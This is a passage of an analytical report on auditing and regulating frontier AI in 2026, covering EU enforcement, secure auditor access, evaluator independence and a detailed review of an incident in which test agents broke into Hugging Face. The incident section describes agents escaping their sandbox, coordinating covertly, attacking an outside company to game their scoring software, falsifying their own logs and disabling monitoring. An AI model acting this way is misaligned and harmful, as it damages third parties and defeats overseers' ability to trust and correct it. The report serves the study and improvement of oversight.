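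The question about outside evaluators could be important because the answers should give the Commission a fuller picture of current access than Charnock and colleagues could get from public documents. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not responding.

In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These actions are all still the first step, and none of these reports describes an inspection of a model under Article 92.

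The AI Office may struggle to carry out many inspections. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office as significantly under-resourced and notes that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Pour Demain, a Brussels organisation where one of Charnock's co-authors works, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

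Critics also want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

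Three weeks is not slow for a first request. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger, however, and had experience from competition cases. Online platforms also change less from year to year than frontier models do, so a year-long evaluation could end with findings about a model that the developer has already retired.

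More access would not solve every problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) supports access but points out that developers still partly define what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. An inspector with the model's weights could repeat a developer's test and get the same score without learning why the developer considered that score good enough. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would require companies to disclose them but leave companies free to make them. Hungary has gone further on access by proposing that the EU place safety teams inside frontier companies.

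### Secrets, theft and privacy

Developers have reasons to resist deep access, and some apply even to modest requests. Output probabilities, for example, can reveal part of a model's design. To produce them, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table of weights, which gives a raw score for each possible token. If the list has 8,000 numbers, the scores can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, however many tokens there are. Someone who collects enough scores can count those ways and so learn the length of the list, which is called the model's width. Competitors would like to know this, although it is far from enough to copy the model.

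Stolen weights would do much more harm, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to remove its safety training. Every extra copy, including one on a regulator's computers, would also need protection. Casper and colleagues point out that a simple ban on sharing weights would be a poor safeguard. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief, while certain calculations that combine weights with activations could let someone reconstruct the weights without receiving them.

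Documents can also be dangerous. Transcripts of a biological weapons test may contain hazardous details, and a list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help anyone trying to get past it. Training data and user logs can contain personal information, which an auditor may have no right to see. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Casper and colleagues reply that employees are probably a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

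Other industries let inspectors see valuable secrets, and several of their methods would work for AI.

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Auditors use the model in a secure room at the developer's offices | Travel and staff time; the developer controls the building |
| Research interface | Auditors send their analysis to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there | Nobody has yet combined full flexibility with strong security |
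| Mock model | Auditors build their tests on a stand-in, and the developer runs them on the real model | The auditor must trust that the developer ran them properly |
| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a processor runs an agreed test, and each side sees only the agreed result | Still slow or awkward for very large calculations |
| Staged access | Auditors start with limited, temporary accounts and get more if the evaluation requires it | A model that hides a skill in early tests may never reach the later ones |
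| Legal duties | Confidentiality agreements, and penalties for leaks or conflicts of interest | They deter leaks but can't undo one |

On-site inspection has a long history. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. A frontier model may be easier to inspect in one way, since an auditor can work on it through a screen without being able to take anything away. But knowing what to look for is harder, because an AI auditor is often looking for behaviour that nobody has described yet, while a nuclear inspector mostly accounts for known material.

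The EU rules rely heavily on legal duties. Under the July regulation, the European Commission must check that outside experts have suitable security before it appoints them, and can dismiss them if that security lapses. Developers submit documents such as Model Reports through EU SEND, a platform the Commission uses to keep them confidential. If the Commission prepares to fine a company, named outside lawyers and technical experts working for that company can normally see the full file, but the company's own staff see a version without other firms' secrets. These measures protect documents reasonably well but would not be enough for the weights of a frontier model, which inspectors should examine on the developer's servers whenever they can.

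A secure enclave could also help with the recruitment agent. Suppose a national authority wants to know whether the model inside the agent infers applicants' sex from CVs without names. The authority encrypts 1,000 CVs and a program that trains a probe, and the developer supplies the model. The enclave runs the program and releases only the probe's accuracy on CVs not used to train it. This keeps the applicants' data hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the authority. If the CVs came from equal numbers of men and women, an accuracy close to 50% would be some evidence that the model doesn't make the inference. A high accuracy would be a reason to run further tests with altered CVs. For now the developer would have to agree to use the enclave, because national authorities have no clear power to demand it.

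## Who carries out audits, and what they may publish

The seventh assumption behind the rules is that inspectors are competent and independent. Access does little for inspectors who don't know what to look for or can't report what they find. The EU rules let the recruitment firm assess its own agent without an outside inspector. Frontier developers began giving a few outsiders much deeper access in 2026, but each company negotiated its own terms.

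### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company, above any legal minimum | The company | Nothing automatic; an authority may act if it later finds a breach |
| Evaluator that the developer chooses and pays | The developer | The contract | The evaluator, usually after the developer's review | The developer decides |
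| Evaluator embedded in the company | The developer or the evaluator's other funders | Negotiation, sometimes as the work proceeds | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Publicity, or a complaint to the company's leadership |
| State body with legal powers | Mostly taxpayers | The law and the authority | The authority, within confidentiality rules | Orders, fines or removal from the market |

Only a state body can impose anything on a company without its agreement, and only if the law gives it that power, as it does for the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

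A developer that hires its own evaluators can keep a great deal of control over what they disclose. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and to keep their own work and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors may still hope to be hired again.

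A developer could also try several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each evaluator has a 50% chance of missing. If three evaluators worked independently, the chance that at least one would miss the fault and give the model a clean report would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for auditors in this way.

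Embedded evaluators work inside the company, often on its equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of them "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

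Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Yet Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Accenture meets that standard. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, but says neither exists yet.

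### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

Two companies can both say that outsiders have audited them even if one audit was far more thorough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
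| AAL-2 | The same, plus conclusions about company-wide risks, with less reliance on the company's statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not significantly deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

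Suppose a developer claims to monitor every agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor but accept the developer's list of agents. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and search internal records for agents missing from the list. At AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to detect agents the developer had deliberately hidden, perhaps by accounting for all of the developer's computing power.

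Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. METR's work inside Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, because METR's staff can look things up for themselves.

Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company couldn't have faked, and such evidence is scarce. In the experiments on agents' logs, a hash chain passed every check after the software had falsified the entries. In the study of access, even a probe that could read every layer of a small model was poor at spotting falsified responses. Some of the material an auditor would need is also too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI tools will be able to analyse it, although the auditor would then have to trust the tool. They want the leading developers to take part in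 early trials of both levels.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. They think risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so an audit should cover internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions, as well as the products on sale.

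Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company might already have been using a misaligned model internally, where it could start an unauthorised copy of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. The company's ability to stop this depends partly on its procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning.

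Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) showed that outsiders with deep access could find gaps in a developer's internal safeguards.

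A wider audit would also catch faults that tests of the recruitment firm's agent would miss. For example, the agent could pass every bias test while support staff switched off the approval step for impatient customers.

### Cost, capture and box-ticking

Audits on this scale are expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI that will occupy six people for four months on a single family of risks: models that try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a small software firm can't, so audits of whole companies make most sense for the few developers whose models many others build on.

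A second objection is that auditors can become too close to the companies they audit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, which makes the comparison with bank supervisors misleading. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

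Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

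These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, and METR has published several that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. But readers can't tell which questions an evaluator with such ties chose not to ask. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator with weaker ties would have the same problem if the developer could end its access.

The third objection is that audits turn into box-ticking, which Brundage and colleagues also fear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Without these, an auditor could confirm little more than that a company had run its tests.

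As a partial answer, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This is much better than checking that a file exists. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight. Experts will still disagree about how much evidence is enough, and Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can help develop standards.

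### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

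Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to those people, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. According to Anthropic, evaluators it has worked with before pick their own methods and decide what to publish, but firms new to its models must submit their reports for its approval until they know those models better. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on entire reports. It said its cuts usually concern secret details, and that evaluators are free to tell readers when a lot is missing. Neither reply really contradicts the Reuters story, and Anthropic's confirms part of it.

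The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic gives a second reason for secrecy, that some safety information could help malicious actors. Both concerns are legitimate, but another of Reuters' sources said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The amount of computing power a company gives its internal agents could be an example of this overlap.

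In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed some of the forms that publication rights can take. Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is released, publish after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the report, or leave publication to the company. A company can also promise in advance to reproduce an independent report in full in its model card.

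The terms that emerged in October and November mostly allow evaluators to publish after redaction. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its six weeks of work:

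- Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace
- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access
- Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally
- a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings

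Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI to approve every publication. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, though, because outsiders otherwise know least about those models. The board committee will see the results, but a board has its own reasons to keep bad news private.

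*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication could help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that staff ignored a safety rule.

Evaluators who can't publish everything can at least say how much is missing. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report* that companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and made it an essential part of its agreement.

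In one of its reviews of Anthropic, METR read the confidential version of the company's August report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The confidential version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public learned from the review that Anthropic's wording had made the speed-up sound smaller than it probably was, but couldn't check METR's calculation because much of the evidence remained secret.

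### What employees may tell an evaluator

Staff can tell evaluators about problems that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

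If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

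Critics had particular reason to worry about these limits because OpenAI had announced in October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

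Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which rule the researchers broke, if they broke one. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say little. A written policy that lists permitted topics and contacts would protect both staff and secrets better than a general duty of confidentiality.

### How many evaluators are qualified

Frontier AI auditors have no accreditation scheme, so there is no register from which to count them. The companies' choices give a rough idea of how many there are. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have named six organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. METR works with both companies. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract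 work.

The teams are also small, with six people from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI. If evaluators could not work at two developers at once, METR would have to keep a separate team for each developer or choose between them.

Many more companies test AI systems for clients, but that work alone doesn't qualify them to judge a frontier developer. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

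### Accreditation, payment and legal protection

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties, so an auditor who is good at cybersecurity wouldn't automatically qualify to assess biological risks. The EU's notified bodies already need official approval of this kind, but they don't assess hiring tools or general-purpose models.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that might lose all its clients this way has a strong reason not to go easy on one of them. But the new body would struggle to identify poor audits as long as experts disagree about what a good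 audit involves.

They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, every frontier developer could pay into a common fund whose managers would assign auditors. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular developer, although developers might lobby the managers. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. Waiting periods would help with the ties that Gyges describes, but they would temporarily keep some of the few qualified people from auditing.

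Evaluators also face legal risks, because trying to defeat a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection (a "safe harbour") for good-faith auditing and research. It would apply only to auditors who follow established practice, and lawmakers would have to write it so that victims of real harm could still hold someone liable. Employees who talk to auditors would need separate protection, such as whistleblower law.

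Customers and insurers could create demand for better audits before any law requires them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would make some of these arrangements compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

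David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is somewhat convincing for embedded evaluators, because Anthropic could afford them more easily than a new rival could and already works with several of the few qualified organisations. It is less convincing for the waiting period and the power to block training, which would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

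The bigger risk of capture lies in who appoints the evaluators, a question that also arises for the annual audits in the proposed FRONTIER Act. If developers choose them, the largest companies will keep much of the influence they have now. A public body could instead assign evaluators from an accredited list, but so few organisations are qualified that it might often have to assign the same evaluators the developer would have chosen.

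## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the break-in using logs, raw chains of thought and AI-run analysis, on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a task from the ExploitGym benchmark. Some escaped the test environment, found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on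 21 July that its models were responsible.

### Three visits and a growing set of records

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three had transcripts that each recorded one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board the agents used, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

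| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285, which OpenAI had selected | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of it |

The investigators discovered the gap when they picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for their authors in the 285 transcripts. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that a simple text search linked to the board.

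The investigators checked another sample of 100 messages against the larger set. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent. With one message in 100 untraced, up to about 4.7% of all messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. Wijk and colleagues put the coverage at "well over 95%", which is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports, although the text search is further evidence for it.

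### How many agents took part, and why

The text search returned 1,196 transcripts, consistent with the report's figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain. A language model read all the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped to prepare the attack, for instance by searching for exposed passwords, so the count includes agents that never entered Hugging Face's systems. A similar scan for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the count of attackers could also be somewhat wrong.

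OpenAI at first said that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored them worked so they could fool it. The researchers had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts could assign each agent more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
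|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they labeled about 60 agents as motivated by the scoring software and about 30 as motivated by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

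Other evidence strengthens the conclusion. Many agents had correctly concluded that their task was impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. They had also found another way to produce the answer the test asked for. They did not use it because they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them, though OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written for an examiner, because they wrote openly about cheating and seemed to expect that the scoring software would not look at it. Written reasoning can still leave out what drives a model. These agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. A scan found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

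### Falsified records and unreliable analysts

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. One transcript shows a harmless test command with a result that the command could not have produced. These agents tampered with their own records without anyone asking them to, whereas in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, researchers made the logging software record false information. The investigators found only falsified entries that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

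OpenAI's copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another summarised an attacker's deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive.

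GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught any. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own computers, could have provided a second reading without any transcripts leaving the company.

Some of these findings are therefore more certain than others. The existence of the message board and the attack is beyond reasonable doubt, and the rough number of agents on the board is well supported. The number of attackers and the split between motives are good estimates. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on an AI analyst detecting deception.

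### The terms of the inquiry

Goyal and colleagues present the inquiry as an example of how little authority outside investigators have. METR's own account largely confirms their description but adds some context.

| Description by Goyal and colleagues | Account by Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Three researchers | Confirmed |
| Six days at OpenAI's offices | Confirmed, but the original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice |
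| Seven agreed questions | Confirmed. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed |
| No ability to query the main model | Confirmed. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Confirmed. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 |

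Goyal and colleagues also call this the only external investigation. That depends on what counts as external, because OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood, however, published their own report.

The redactions seem to have weakened the investigators' report only slightly. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their report also contains far more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI's own report, which has almost none in the models' own words, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

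The limits on scope mattered more, because a regulator deciding whether OpenAI should resume such tests would need answers to most of the questions left out. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. They also covered only events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

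METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

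### Whether outsiders could have found the problem earlier

The inquiry shows that outsiders can reconstruct a very complicated incident in detail if the developer has kept the records and shares them. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders could prevent such an incident, because METR began work more than two weeks after the attack ended.

Warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI. Its researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator rights over an internal system, and on 4 July heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, fixed the weakness it had found and let tests restart on 7 July. The agents began exchanging messages again the next day.

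An embedded evaluator who saw the outage reports might have asked whether agents could still communicate. But OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the tests go ahead, so access alone might not have been enough. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to notice anything. Outsiders without OpenAI's consent had almost no chance of finding the problem. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the public never had access to, and tests of a single agent would not have revealed what hundreds would do together.

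### Which reporting duties applied

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. KQED reports that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. KQED and Goyal et al. also say that the definition excludes behaviour during evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

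Excluding evaluations from incident reporting makes sense when testers provoke bad behaviour that stays inside the laboratory, because developers would otherwise have to report every test that provoked it. The exclusion is hard to justify once the behaviour reaches another company's computers. Even if the incident had been reportable, it might not have become public, because the developer reports to the state.

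The EU's position is less clear. Article 55 of the AI Act already required providers of new models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Commission could not enforce this until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The separate rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply and would not normally cover a model in a hacking test.

OpenAI could raise two objections to a duty under Article 55. First, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so it might not cover the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but only about 5% of the attacking agents ran on it. Second, it is debatable whether the break-in did the kind of harm that makes an incident "serious".

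The complaint by MEP Brando Benifei that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post is therefore a strong criticism of the system, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. The Commission has since reportedly opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. In a case like this, a whistleblower could use it to alert the AI Office before the company had decided whether it had to report the incident.

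### The lawsuit and other compulsory powers

US states used more general powers. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

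California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state calls this conduct a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the suit also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and asks for civil penalties.

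*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The earlier outage and message boards may help the state argue this. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

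Boone also reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Companies may publish less if states use their reports against them in court. But a lawsuit could give California access to records that METR agreed not to examine, including those on OpenAI's safeguards.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face break-in routinely and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter suggests making this compulsory for incidents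 above a set severity if companies refuse.

Such a law would also have to require companies to preserve evidence. When OpenAI replaced the affected internal system on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there. METR's investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.
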